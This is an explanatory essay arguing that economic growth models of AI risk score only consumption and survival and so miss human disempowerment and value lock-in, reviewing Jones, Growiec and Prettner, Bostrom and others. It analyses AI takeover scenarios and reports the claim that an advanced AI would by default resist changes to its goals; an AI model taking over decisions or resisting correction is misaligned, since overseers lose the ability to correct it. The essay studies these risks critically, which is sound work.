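# Why consumption-based welfare measures miss human disempowerment and value lock-in

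## Welfare measures, loss of control and value lock-in: the basic concepts

A consumption-based welfare measure is a score for a society based on what people consume and how long they live, sometimes with leisure and inequality added. Economists use such scores to compare living standards across countries and, more recently, to judge whether the growth that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might bring would justify its dangers. The scores improve on gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces, which rises when people work longer hours and doesn't account for the leisure they give up. But they don't measure who makes a society's decisions. A population could live long and comfortably while machines or a small ruling group made every important decision, and a score based on consumption and survival would be no lower.

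### How economists turn a life into a score

Consumption-based welfare measures are built from flow utility, the welfare a person gets in one period. In the simplest models it depends only on consumption, c, and economists write it as u(c). Utility rises with consumption, but each extra dollar adds less than the one before, which economists call diminishing marginal utility. An extra $1,000 a year therefore does more for someone living on $5,000 than for someone living on $100,000.

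Most of the models use constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) utility, in which a single parameter, γ, sets how quickly extra consumption loses value. At γ = 1, utility is logarithmic, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount and utility can grow without limit. When γ is above 1, utility has an upper limit. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), which weighs AI-driven growth against the risk of human extinction, calibrates a version with γ = 2. On a scale where death is zero, today's average American has a utility of 6 and the upper limit is 7. Doubling that person's consumption raises utility to 6.5, and multiplying it by ten raises utility to 6.9.

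A lifetime score adds up flow utility over the years, after two adjustments. Discounting gives later years less weight: at 1 per cent a year, a year of life seven decades away counts about half as much as the present one. Survival probability then scales each year by the chance that the person is alive to enjoy it. If β is the yearly discount factor, S(a) the probability of reaching age a, and c(a) consumption at that age, the score is

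U = the sum over all ages a of βᵃ × S(a) × u(c(a)).

Without discounting or growth, this reduces to life expectancy multiplied by average flow utility. An economist scores a whole society by adding up its members' scores, and can treat extinction much like an individual death. Since death counts as zero, a 4 per cent chance that everybody dies at once takes 4 per cent off the expected total.

Setting death at zero doesn't determine how far above zero an ordinary year of life is. Economists estimate this using the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is based on what people would pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to eliminate a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so their VSL is $10 million. Jones uses roughly that figure for a 40-year-old American with 40 years left to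 live. A year of life is then worth about $250,000, or about six times average yearly consumption of $40,000, and he chooses a constant in the utility function to match that ratio.

That constant has to account for everything that makes Americans want to stay alive beyond what the last dollar buys them. This presumably includes family and health, and may include some freedom to run their own affairs. The function doesn't separate these things, and the constant stays the same in every future the model covers, including futures where people have lost some of them.

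Utility has no natural unit, so economists measure it in consumption. A consumption equivalent is the change in consumption that a person would value as much as some other change in their life. Jones and Klenow (2010), in *Beyond GDP?*, built an index of living standards on this idea. They imagine a person who will live as a randomly chosen resident of a country, and calculate the fraction of American consumption that would make that person indifferent between living in the United States and living in, say, France. In 2005, French consumption per person was 60 per cent of the American level. But the French lived about three years longer, worked 535 hours a year per person against 877, and had a more equal distribution of consumption. Each of these differences added roughly ten percentage points, which brought France to 92 per cent of the American living standard.

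Jones and Klenow's index counts leisure, which nobody buys in a shop, because they gave it a term in the utility function. They acknowledge that they leave out direct benefits from the natural environment, public safety and political freedom. If a country abolished elections while its people went on consuming, working and dying at the same rates, its place in the index would not change.

Jones and Klenow also apply one utility function to everybody, which produces some odd values of a statistical life (VSL). The online *Appendix for "Beyond GDP?"* (Jones and Klenow, 2016) starts from a VSL of about $6 million in the United States and derives $1.2 million for a 40-year-old in Mexico and around $200,000 in China. These figures come from evaluating the function at lower consumption, not from asking Mexican or Chinese workers what they would pay to reduce their risk of death.

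### Consumption, preferences and experience

Economists often use "welfare" to mean at least three different things. Consumption is a proxy for welfare, useful because statisticians can measure it. But it can mislead even about the welfare it is meant to track. A patient who starts paying for dialysis consumes more than before and is no better off than a healthy neighbour. Jones and Klenow themselves note that health and health spending may move in opposite directions within a country.

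Welfare may also mean the satisfaction of preferences, so that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. The VSL and the consumption equivalent both rely on this idea, since they are based on trades that people would accept. Consumption-based measures are in effect preference-based, but they leave out most preferences.

Welfare may also mean good experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* defines hedonism as the view that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. The economist Ng (1990) used "preference welfarism" for a social score built on what people prefer and "welfare welfarism" for one built on their happiness.

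One example shows how consumption, experience and preference satisfaction differ. Suppose that a woman votes in every election, but officials throw her ballot away and she never finds out. Her consumption and her experience are the same as if it had been counted. But she wanted her vote to count, and it does not. Her life has gone slightly worse on a preference view but not on a hedonist view, and consumption statistics will be the same.

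Philosophers add objective-list theories, on which some things, such as friendship or knowledge, benefit people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Someone who puts self-government on the list will think the woman has lost something even if she never cared about elections.

### Welfarism

Welfarism is the view that the goodness of a state of affairs depends only on the welfare of the individuals in it. Amartya Sen, the economist who popularized the term, is also the view's best-known critic. Under welfarist principles, freedom and individual autonomy are valuable only for their contribution to well-being (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1999, *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*), so welfarism might seem to be the reason the models leave out control.

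But Blackorby and colleagues insist on a broad account of welfare because nothing else counts for a welfarist. Their list of its components includes autonomy, liberty, understanding and accomplishment alongside pleasure and good health. They also deny that a person's utility must match his or her actual preferences, since people can be irrational, altruistic or badly informed. On their account, a loss of autonomy can lower welfare directly, before it affects income or mood.

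Scoring a society by consumption therefore involves two separate steps. The first is welfarism, which judges how good a society is by the welfare of its members. The second is the decision to measure that welfare by consumption and survival, which a welfarist can reject. Much of the dispute about human control depends on which step a critic means to challenge.

### Control, agency and voice

Human control is the ability of people, individually or together, to make and later revise the decisions that shape their society. The power to revise matters as much as the power to decide. A parliament that can choose anything once but never reconsider has less control than one that can reverse its mistakes.

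Agency and political voice are related to control but narrower. Agency is a person's ability to set goals and act on them, as distinct from how well off the person is. Political voice means effective ways of influencing collective decisions, such as free elections, speech and association. A prosperous foreign resident who runs her own firm and chooses her own friends has a good deal of agency but, without a vote, little political voice. People can also have political voice without full control. For example, the voters of a colony may elect an assembly that has real power over schools and roads, while the colonial power's government decides on war, trade and the constitution.

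Comfortable disempowerment means that people are alive and materially well off but humans have lost control. The nearest description in the AI literature is in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that humans could lose influence as machines replace them in many small steps. It calls humans disempowered when they are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". In its account, people steer society partly through explicit acts such as voting and consumer choice, and partly without meaning to, because economies and states have so far needed human labour and thought. In a milder case, which the paper calls "relative disempowerment", people keep substantial wealth and purchasing power in absolute terms while their share of economic influence shrinks. Growth may be rapid in this case, and the prosperity may make the loss of influence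 hard to notice.

Relative disempowerment in this sense is mainly economic. People with a shrinking share of the economy might still keep political power, at least for a time, and people with large capital holdings might lose it. Comfortable disempowerment is broader. It is the loss of control over the decisions that shape society, however people had exercised that control.

### Value lock-in

Value lock-in is a state in which one set of values or one regime is so entrenched that later people cannot change it. *Value lock-in*, a 2022 EA Forum reference entry, applies the term to the largest possible case, in which nobody can still change the values that determine the long-term future of life originating on Earth.

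Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay on which effects of present choices could last, objects that defining lock-in as an inescapable state misses some of the central cases, in which rulers could change their views and remake society but never do. The essay prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman that is based on uncertainty. Before a global value lock-in, powerful actors might end up with any of many different values. Afterwards, only a much smaller set remains, and it is very unlikely that any powerful actor will adopt values from outside it. Under this definition, lock-in is a matter of degree, with no sharp line between it and ordinary lasting influence. The people who live under the locked-in values are unable to change them, while those who hold power may be constrained only by their own settled wishes.

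Lock-in has been rare in history because rulers die, their heirs disagree with them, and the institutions they leave behind gradually change. Forethought's essay describes how advanced AI could remove these limits. A dominant state might write a constitution, train an AI system to enforce it, keep copies of it in several places, and periodically reload the original to check that its successors still follow the same goals. No such system exists, and the essay presents this scenario as a possibility likely enough to plan for.

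People can lose control without any lock-in. For example, a bankrupt city might hand its taxes, hiring and planning to an appointed manager for three years, after which the elected council resumes its powers. The residents do not control their city during those years. If they could dismiss the manager at any time, they would have kept control, because they could still revise what they had decided. Either way, there is no lock-in, because the arrangement ends and nothing has fixed what the residents will value or vote for afterwards.

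Value lock-in can also leave the people who impose it in full control. For example, a ruling council might have members who no longer age, command every police and military machine, and are certain of their creed. They could change the creed at any time but never will, and nobody born later can make them. Everybody else would live under values they had no part in choosing and cannot change.

### The criticism and its two readings

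A consumption-based measure gives the same score to any two futures in which people have the same consumption in every year and the same probability of surviving to each year, regardless of what those people can decide. A change in control affects the score only if it changes consumption or survival. Measures that also count leisure and inequality still give two futures the same score if they match on those as well. If one of the futures instead offers a dollar a year more per head, it scores higher, even if only the people in the other future govern themselves.

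The measure captures some losses of control. Kulveit and colleagues also describe an "absolute disempowerment" in which people struggle to meet basic needs within an ostensibly wealthy economy. The score would fall steeply in that case because people would lack necessities. Control has instrumental value here, since it protects consumption and life. The criticism concerns losses of control that occur while people's consumption and lives are secure.

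The claim that consumption-based welfare measures miss disempowerment and value lock-in has two readings. On the preference reading, the measures omit something that people want. People would give up some consumption to keep a say in how their society runs, much as they give up income for leisure, and a measure that ignores this trade-off misstates their welfare by their own standards. An economist can accept this without abandoning welfarism or the preference view of welfare. The remedy would be to add a term to the utility function, though it is an open question how large that term is and whether anyone can measure it.

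On the objective reading, the measure omits something that is good whether or not people want it. This claim is stronger and harder to test, and it can mean two things. Heathwood (2010) warns against confusing what is intrinsically good for a person with what is intrinsically good. The first possible meaning is that governing oneself makes a person's life go better for them, even if they are indifferent to it. This is still a form of welfarism, with an objective list in place of preferences. The second is that the world is better if it contains a self-governing humanity, even if no individual's life goes better as a result, and only this view breaks with welfarism.

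In most present-day cases the readings agree, because most people who lose their say also mind losing it. They disagree about a possibility that Forethought's essay takes seriously. After very capable AI arrives, a dictator might not need surveillance or force, because the population "will have been designed" to endorse the regime. Those people would not want a vote. Even if an economist carefully added their preferences to the score, the term for control would be zero, and the preference reading would give no grounds for objecting on their behalf. The only grounds would come from counting the wishes of people alive before the population was designed, who may care a great deal about what comes after them.

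## How growth models of AI risk score a world without human control

Economists who study the dangers of advanced AI mostly ask how much risk of human extinction is worth accepting for faster growth. Their models usually have no term for who runs society, and in one recent model the best outcome requires an AI takeover.

### Jones's stopping rule

The simplest of these models comes from Jones's 2023 working paper, which the journal *American Economic Review: Insights* published as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024). Suppose that AI raises the growth rate to g, but that each year of using it carries a probability δ of ending the world. Society chooses T, the number of years to use it. Consumption per person then rises from c₀ to

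c = c₀ × e^(gT),

and the probability that humanity survives is e^(−δT). To keep the problem simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, after which the survivors consume c forever. With N people and a discount rate ρ, expected utility is

EU = e^(−δT) × (N/ρ) × u(c₀ × e^(gT)).

Death counts as zero, so the branch in which humanity dies out adds nothing.

Using AI for slightly longer costs each person a probability δ of losing u(c), their whole flow utility. In return, consumption grows at rate g, which is worth g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the utility of one extra unit of consumption. Population and discounting scale the cost and the benefit equally, so N and ρ cancel. Setting the cost equal to the benefit and dividing by c × u′(c) gives the point at which society should stop:

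v(c*) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c).

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, about 6 for the average American today. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and each extra dollar adds less. Society should keep using AI until v reaches the ratio of growth to risk.

Jones sets g at 10 per cent a year and tries two values of δ, 1 and 2 per cent, which he calls "completely made up". When δ is 1 per cent, g/δ is 10, so v has to rise from 6 to 10. How much consumption must grow to achieve this depends on γ. Suppose today's consumption is 1. With log utility (γ = 1), v(c) = 6 + log c, so consumption has to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. With γ = 2, v(c) = 7c − 1, and an increase of about 57 per cent is enough.

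| γ | Final consumption at δ = 1% (today = 1) | Years of AI use at δ = 1% | Total extinction risk at δ = 1% | Years of AI use at δ = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 54.60 | 40.0 | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% | 0 |

At δ = 2 per cent, the ratio is 5. A year of life is already worth more than 5, so society should never start, regardless of γ.

These results don't depend on who makes decisions while AI is in use. If forty years of AI use handed every ministry, court and central bank to machines but left growth and survival unaffected, the best choice with log utility would still be to use AI for forty years.

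Jones's introduction mentions the risk that "humans could be left behind or even annihilated", but his equations include a term only for annihilation. The model could account for human control by making utility depend on it as well as on consumption, or by treating survival without control as a third outcome with its own probability and value.

### Two worlds compared

Suppose that people in one world govern themselves and consume as much as the average American does today (c = 1), while people in another have no control over their society but consume 55 times as much. Both populations are equally likely to survive. Jones does not make this comparison, and the figures are illustrative arithmetic based on his calibration.

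His utility function is 6 + log c when γ = 1, 7 − 1/c when γ = 2, and 6.5 − 1/(2c²) when γ = 3. Each version gives the free world a score of 6. Each also gives the same value to a small change from today's consumption, so a unit of utility is worth about the same in each row of the table.

| γ | Free world, c = 1 | Powerless world, c = 55 | Difference | Share of today's consumption with the same value |
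|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 6 | 10.0 | 4.0 | 98% |
| 2 | 6 | 6.98 | 0.98 | 50% |
| 3 | 6 | 6.50 | 0.50 | 29% |

The powerless world ranks first in every row because the scores leave out control. With log utility, the ranking reverses only if losing control lowers flow utility by more than 4.0 units a year, which is as bad as losing 98 per cent of today's consumption. With γ = 2, the threshold is only 0.98 units, which is as bad as losing half of today's consumption.

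The omission matters more when utility has an upper limit. With γ = 2 the limit is 7, so no amount of consumption can put the powerless world more than one unit ahead. If losing control lowers welfare by more than one unit, the free world is better however rich the powerless one is. With log utility, enough growth can make up for any fixed loss. Consumption would have to grow by a factor of 2.7 to offset a one-unit loss, which takes ten years at 10 per cent growth.

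Jones regards values of γ above 1 as standard in economics, and they reduce the extinction risk worth taking in his model. Extra consumption adds so little to welfare at these values that the model's results are also sensitive to any other difference between two futures.

The comparison assumes that losing control reduces utility by a fixed amount, however rich people are. The loss might instead be like losing a fixed share of consumption. That share would then have to be 98 per cent in every row to bring consumption from 55 back down to 1, and the upper limit on utility would make no difference. Jones's calibration cannot be used to tell which assumption is better, because it is based on what people will pay to avoid dying. Even if the loss of utility is fixed, the threshold with γ = 2 is high, since people would have to value control as much as half of what they now consume.

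### Growth, longer lives and the acceptable risk

The free world in this comparison never grows, unlike real alternatives. In Jones's more realistic second model, consumption grows at 2 per cent a year without AI. With AI, it grows at 10 per cent, or becomes infinite immediately in what he calls a singularity. Adopting AI carries a one-time risk, δ, that everybody dies. AI might also halve the death rate from 1 per cent a year to 0.5 per cent, which would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

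Society should adopt AI if the risk is below a cut-off,

δ* = 1 − (welfare without AI) / (welfare with AI).

| γ | 10% growth | Singularity | 10% growth, death rate halved | Singularity, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log) | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

A 4.9 per cent chance of extinction lowers expected welfare as much as a certain loss of 4.9 per cent of welfare. These cut-offs therefore also give the share of welfare that a certain loss of control would have to take away before society did better without AI. With γ = 2 and 10 per cent growth, that loss is about 0.33 units of flow utility a year, a third of the figure in the static comparison, because the free world is now growing too.

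Longer lives have the opposite effect. Jones notes that deaths prevented by medicine and deaths from extinction are "in the same units", so diminishing returns to consumption do not reduce the value of preventing deaths. With γ = 2, halving the death rate raises the cut-off from 4.9 to 29.0 per cent. To reverse the ranking, the loss from losing control would then have to be about 2.0 units a year, six times as large as before.

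The cut-off is above 90 per cent in a variant that gives more weight to the future and assumes a singularity and a halved death rate. A world in which machines made every decision and kept people alive for two centuries would therefore score very well, even with γ at 2 or 3.

### Takeover as the route to abundance

Other economists also divide the future into growth and extinction. After the arrival of AI that can do all human work, civilisation will "either strongly accelerate its growth, or vanish", according to Growiec (2024), in *Existential risk from transformative AI*. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, replace this pair with a tree of outcomes, which has four probabilities:

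- p₁ is the probability that transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that performs every economically valuable task better than people do.
- p₂ is the probability that it then takes over.
- p₃ is the probability that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start.
- p₄ is the probability that its goals are good at first but it cannot correct them when they turn out to be wrong.

The probability of doom is the sum of the two bad paths:

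p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If each probability is one half, p(doom) is 19 per cent. The other outcomes are a world without transformative AI, one that has it but avoids a takeover, and "cornucopia", in which an AI with good and correctable goals takes over.

Two forecasts with similar values of p(doom) can differ greatly in the probability that people lose control. When every probability is one half, the probability of a takeover is 25 per cent (p₁ × p₂). Growiec and Prettner also construct a scenario to match Elon Musk's public estimates, with p₁ = 1, p₂ = 0.8 and both p₃ and p₄ at 0.1. In this scenario p(doom) is lower, at 15 per cent, but the probability of a takeover is 80 per cent. Most of those takeovers lead to cornucopia, so they do not count as doom.

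Growiec and Prettner use "takeover" to mean that AI makes the most important decisions "without the possibility of humans to interfere". A takeover need not be violent, since people might hand over decisions voluntarily to cut costs or keep up with competitors. They expect it to be irreversible because AI's abilities would grow much faster than people's.

Growiec and Prettner think that very rapid growth requires an AI takeover, because managers, politicians and generals make decisions more slowly than machines, and an economy that depends on those decisions cannot grow as fast as one run by machines. They therefore assume growth of 1.75 per cent a year without a takeover and between 5 and 40 per cent with one.

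Growiec and Prettner measure welfare in both cases as the discounted sum of utility from consumption, written W₀ without a takeover and W_A in cornucopia. The two formulas differ only in the growth rate, which is higher in cornucopia, so W_A is always larger. They describe cornucopia as faster growth "without incurring any additional costs or risks", so a permanent loss of human control does not reduce welfare in their model.

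Cornucopia largely fits the definition of comfortable disempowerment, since people are alive and rich but cannot overrule the system that governs them. The main reason to doubt this is that the scenario requires the AI to be corrigible, which in AI safety usually means that it lets people correct it or shut it down. People who could do that would still have some control. But Growiec and Prettner describe an AI that corrects its own objective after people have lost the power to interfere. It might follow changes in human values closely, but people would be relying on it to do so.

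An AI with good intentions would also have to decide how to add up human welfare. Growiec and Prettner consider three rules it might follow: maximizing total utility, maximizing average utility, or raising the consumption of whoever has least. They warn that many people could fare badly under an AI whose rule differs from their own. All three rules are based on consumption, and none depends on whether people chose the rule.

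### Disempowerment scored as death

Growiec and Prettner do recognize disempowerment as a danger. They define doom as "human extinction or permanent disempowerment", and cite the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of existential risk, which includes futures where humans survive. But their welfare calculations have no separate value for survival without control. When they ask how much risk of misalignment to accept, they compare W₀ with

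W_C = p₃ × 0 + (1 − p₃) × W_A.

In these growth models, zero is the utility of death. Permanent disempowerment therefore does not lower welfare if the AI is benevolent, and counts as being as bad as extinction if it is not.

The next table gives the highest probability of misalignment that a benevolent social planner would accept at a discount rate of 3 per cent. The planner is an imaginary decision-maker who maximizes total welfare.

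| γ | 5% growth after takeover | 10% growth | 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 40% | any risk below 100% | any risk below 100% |
| 1 (log utility) | 8.7% | 19.5% | 45.4% |
| 1.5 | 0.11% | 0.18% | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.0005% | 0.0009% | 0.0012% |

Growiec and Prettner prefer γ = 1.5 and growth of 30 per cent, which gives a limit of 0.28 per cent. Under the same assumptions, the planner would accept certain extinction only if it came at least 196 years after the takeover.

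Scoring disempowerment as death makes the planner more cautious about misaligned AI than a value between death and cornucopia would. If a misaligned AI left people alive with half the welfare of cornucopia, the acceptable probability of misaligned AI would double to 0.56 per cent. If they kept nine-tenths, it would rise to 2.8 per cent.

Assuming that a benevolent takeover does not reduce welfare has the opposite effect. As with Jones's cut-offs, each figure in the table is also the share of welfare that losing control, if it were certain to happen, would have to remove for the planner to prefer no takeover. With γ = 1.5 and growth of 30 per cent, that share is only 0.28 per cent. Growiec and Prettner's claim that cornucopia is always better than no takeover therefore holds only if losing control reduces welfare by less than this.

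A welfare loss of 0.28 per cent is larger than it looks. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of a subsistence minimum, at which life is worth no more than death. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum, far more than any realistic ratio of average consumption to bare subsistence. At that level, utility is so close to its upper limit that it hardly responds to consumption. A person today would have to lose about 60 per cent of their consumption to lose 0.28 per cent of their welfare.

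This choice of scale also explains most of the difference between their results and Jones's. With γ = 2, the acceptable extinction risk for 10 per cent growth is 4.9 per cent in his results and less than a thousandth of one per cent in theirs.

### Lost agency as a side effect of growth

Growiec and Prettner return to human control when they discuss how rapid growth after a takeover could have side effects that build up over time, including pollution, new weapons and harm to people's minds. The mental harms they list include "loss of agency and purpose in an automated world", the loss of social ties and suffering under a dystopian AI. They cite Kulveit and colleagues' work on gradual disempowerment and say that humanity could end up permanently incapacitated without dying out.

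The equations for this scenario nevertheless represent the side effects only as a yearly risk of extinction, which rises with consumption. Loss of agency therefore affects the score only if it makes extinction more likely.

Growiec and Prettner treat value lock-in similarly. They think an advanced AI would by default resist changes to its goals, which would fix its values permanently. They model one harm that could follow. If an AI's values are fixed before anyone learns that growth is dangerous, it may never take precautions, and extinction then becomes certain in the long run. But if the fixed values happened to include enough concern for safety, lock-in would not reduce welfare in their model, even if later generations hated living under those values.

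Their approach extends earlier work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell on how growth affects the risk of extinction while humans are still in charge. In the 2025 version of that work, as Growiec and Prettner restate it, the yearly risk is

m = m̃ × C^ε × x^β.

C is consumption, x is the share of output that society consumes instead of giving up for safety, and the constants m̃, ε and β set the size of the risk and how strongly it responds to C and x. Richer societies face more danger but can also afford more protection. Humanity avoids eventual extinction only if x falls towards zero fast enough. The formula doesn't include how society chooses x, so a parliament and a dictator who made the same sacrifices for safety would face the same risk.

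Growiec and Prettner do discuss who holds the decision right over AI, meaning the authority to choose, regardless of who bears the results. They expect a few political leaders and company heads to decide whether to deploy transformative AI, and think these people are unusually willing to take risks. They represent this by lowering γ to 1 or less, which makes the planner more tolerant of extinction. In this model, excluding the public matters only because it may lead to a worse gamble. If the leaders had the same appetite for risk as the public, excluding the public would make no difference.

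### Spending on safety

The same omission affects estimates of how much to spend on making AI safe. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, a set of slides for a conference of growth economists, Jones (2025) compares AI with the Covid-19 pandemic. He estimates that the United States in effect spent 4 per cent of GDP to reduce a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. If AI is at least as dangerous, similar spending might be justified. He reaches a similar figure from the value of a statistical life. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of GDP per head. Spread over two decades, that is about 5 per cent of GDP a year.

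These calculations leave out how well the spending works, so Jones adds a model in which society divides its income y between consumption c and safety x. It chooses x to maximize

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, with c + x = y.

Here δ(x) is the probability of extinction, which falls as spending rises, β is a discount factor, and V is the value of the future if humanity survives. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, the best choice satisfies

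s / (1 − s) = (effectiveness of spending) × (remaining risk) × (value of life).

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. Even with a low effectiveness of 0.1 and a risk of 0.1 per cent, Jones gets 1.8 per cent when remaining life is worth 180 years of consumption.

He then runs the model 10 million times with different assumptions about the size of the risk, between 0 and 2 per cent, and about how much of it spending can remove. The best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk averages 8.1 per cent and is at least 1 per cent in about 65 per cent of runs. In a third of runs it is zero, because the risk is too small or spending reduces it too little. These figures are based only on the interests of people alive today. With modest concern for future generations, the average rises to 18.4 per cent.

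Near the start of the slides, Jones quotes a question from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "How do we have power over entities more powerful than us, forever?" The question is about control, but the model that follows includes only the risk that everybody dies. In this model, a safety programme that prevented a peaceful and permanent AI takeover would bring no benefit unless it also saved lives. If two programmes cut the risk of extinction equally, one by keeping people in charge and the other by building a benevolent AI ruler, the cheaper one would rank higher.

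Growiec and Prettner's estimates of the value of safety favour a takeover more directly. Assuming log utility and 30 per cent growth, they find that people should give up 87.5 per cent of consumption every year to avoid a 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction. The safe alternative people would be paying for is guaranteed cornucopia, in which an AI takeover goes well.

Andrew Leigh, an Australian politician and economist, also used the two-outcome approach in a May 2026 lecture on extinction risk, which the Australian Treasury published as *The economics of human extinction* (2026). He multiplies the utility of consumption by a survival term that is 1 while humanity exists and 0 afterwards. Leigh allows that a catastrophe might be grouped with extinction if it permanently prevented recovery. But the survival term would still be 1 if people lived comfortably under rulers they could never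 remove.

None of the 2025 and 2026 models by Jones, Growiec and Prettner, or Aschenbrenner and Trammell appears to assign a value between full success and death to a world where humans survive without control. To include that outcome, economists have to make control a variable or a constraint, as some other recent models do.

### The case for leaving control out

Growth economists can reply that a model is useful because it leaves things out. Jones writes that his purpose is "not to provide an exact answer" but to show which economic forces matter. His main finding, that the acceptable risk depends heavily on how fast extra consumption loses value, would be less clear with several other terms in the equation. The omissions he lists include investment in safety and the intuition that a 10 per cent chance of extinction is worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of people, but he does not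 list loss of control.

Growiec and Prettner likewise defend their simplifications as necessary for a "tractable framework". The limitations they discuss concern growth rates, discounting and the form of the utility function.

Starting with extinction is also practical, because economists have decades of evidence on what people will pay to reduce their risk of death. They have no comparable evidence on what people would pay to keep control of their society, and an invented figure could determine the result.

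This defence works well for the most cautious conclusions. If a model already implies that AI should not be built because of the risk of extinction, including the harm from lost control only strengthens that conclusion. In Jones's result for γ = 2 and 10 per cent growth, the acceptable extinction risk is 4.9 per cent. If AI were also certain to cause a loss of control that reduced welfare by 2 per cent, the acceptable risk would fall to 2.9 per cent.

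This defence works less well when a model's results favour AI. Jones's cut-offs for a technology that doubles life expectancy could be much too high if the same technology left people powerless. The defence is weakest for Growiec and Prettner's ranking of cornucopia above a world without a takeover. AI kills nobody in either world, so there is no extinction risk to isolate. The two worlds differ in how fast consumption grows and in whether people keep control, but only the growth affects the model's ranking.

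## Definitions of existential catastrophe in which humans survive

Philosophers who study existential risk, unlike most growth economists, have long treated some futures in which people survive as catastrophes on the scale of extinction. Their definitions are based on humanity's potential, meaning what people and their descendants could still achieve. Whether a rich but powerless humanity has lost its potential depends on the definition, and often on how much of a good future's value lies in people governing themselves.

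### Bostrom's bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorted these outcomes into four classes:

- In a bang, intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster.
- In a crunch, human life continues but can never develop into "posthumanity", a civilization whose members have far greater abilities than people do now.
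- In a shriek, a posthuman civilization arises but achieves only a very narrow band of what is possible and desirable.
- In a whimper, a posthuman civilization arises and then gradually loses almost everything we value.

A rich but powerless humanity could count as a crunch. Bostrom imagines a religious or ecological movement that takes over the world, prevents revolt through surveillance or mind control, and permanently stops technological progress. He cites Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, whose citizens are healthy, well supplied and mostly content. Huxley's world is a crunch because its development has stopped, so it would not be one if its rulers had kept improving their technology, even if the citizens still had no say.

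Surviving humans might be living in what Bostrom calls a shriek. His examples include a stable and intolerant world government that settles for a small part of the good things a posthuman world could contain. A few people could create such a government if they controlled the first superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, and chose its goals. Bostrom thought crunches were much less likely than bangs but gave shrieks a substantial probability. Whether an outcome is a shriek also depends on how good it is, so a world whose rulers had generous and well-chosen values might not be one, even though everybody else would be just as powerless.

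Bostrom comes closer to addressing human control when he explains how bad an outcome must be to count as existential. He calls a risk "terminal" if it kills its victims or permanently ruins their chances of living as they hope to. His examples include a life sentence in prison and the permanent enslavement of a people. A life sentence would still be terminal if the prisoner had good food and medical care. Applied to all of humanity, this test would cover comfortable disempowerment if people wanted to run their own affairs, but not otherwise.

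The loss also has to be permanent. Bostrom classes a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years as endurable, though horrible, because humanity could eventually recover. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter in Calamity Theory, objects that he sets the bar unnecessarily high by putting disasters that cause mass suffering in a lesser category. A world dictatorship that fell after two centuries would not count as an existential catastrophe, even though several generations would have lived under it.

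### Technological maturity and flawed futures

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) reorganized his classification around technological maturity, a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible. Besides extinction, he listed three other categories. In permanent stagnation, humanity never reaches technological maturity. In flawed realization, humanity reaches it in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". In subsequent ruination, humanity reaches it with good prospects but later loses them.

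A rich but powerless humanity counts as a case of permanent stagnation if its rulers keep technology below maturity forever. Bostrom regards this class as purely descriptive, so applying it does not require judging whether people are free or happy. It therefore also includes a self-governing humanity in which every generation freely votes to keep roughly today's technology.

If technology does mature, the relevant class is flawed realization. "Irremediably" means nobody can feasibly fix the flaw later, as would be the case with an AI ruler that people could never remove. "Dismally" means the world can achieve only a small part of the value it might have had. One of Bostrom's examples is a future with vast numbers of very happy minds but without "some other crucial ingredient" of the best futures. Self-government could be that ingredient, although he doesn't name it.

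This definition sets a much higher threshold than a welfare comparison does. In Growiec and Prettner's preferred calibration, a guaranteed loss of 0.28 per cent of welfare would be enough for the planner to reject an AI takeover. Suppose that a permanent loss of control removed 30 per cent of the future's value. A future that kept the remaining 70 per cent would hardly be dismally flawed, so the loss, though enormous, would not be an existential catastrophe.

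Bostrom's scale of severity requires an existential risk to be "crushing", which he describes as causing death or a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life. People who are rich but powerless might live better than anyone does now, so their condition would be crushing only compared with the lives they or their descendants could otherwise have had.

The classification matters in practice because of Bostrom's "maxipok" rule of thumb, which is to maximize the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. If comfortable disempowerment is not quite dismally flawed, it counts as an OK outcome, and maxipok provides no reason to prevent it. Bostrom accepts that there are other moral aims, and these could still provide a reason.

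### Ord's three dystopias

*The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) includes lock-in in its definition of existential catastrophe. In Ord's account, humanity loses its potential when it becomes locked into a bad set of futures. These could be futures without humans (extinction), without civilization (unrecoverable collapse), or in which civilization survives in a terrible form "with little or no value" (unrecoverable dystopia).

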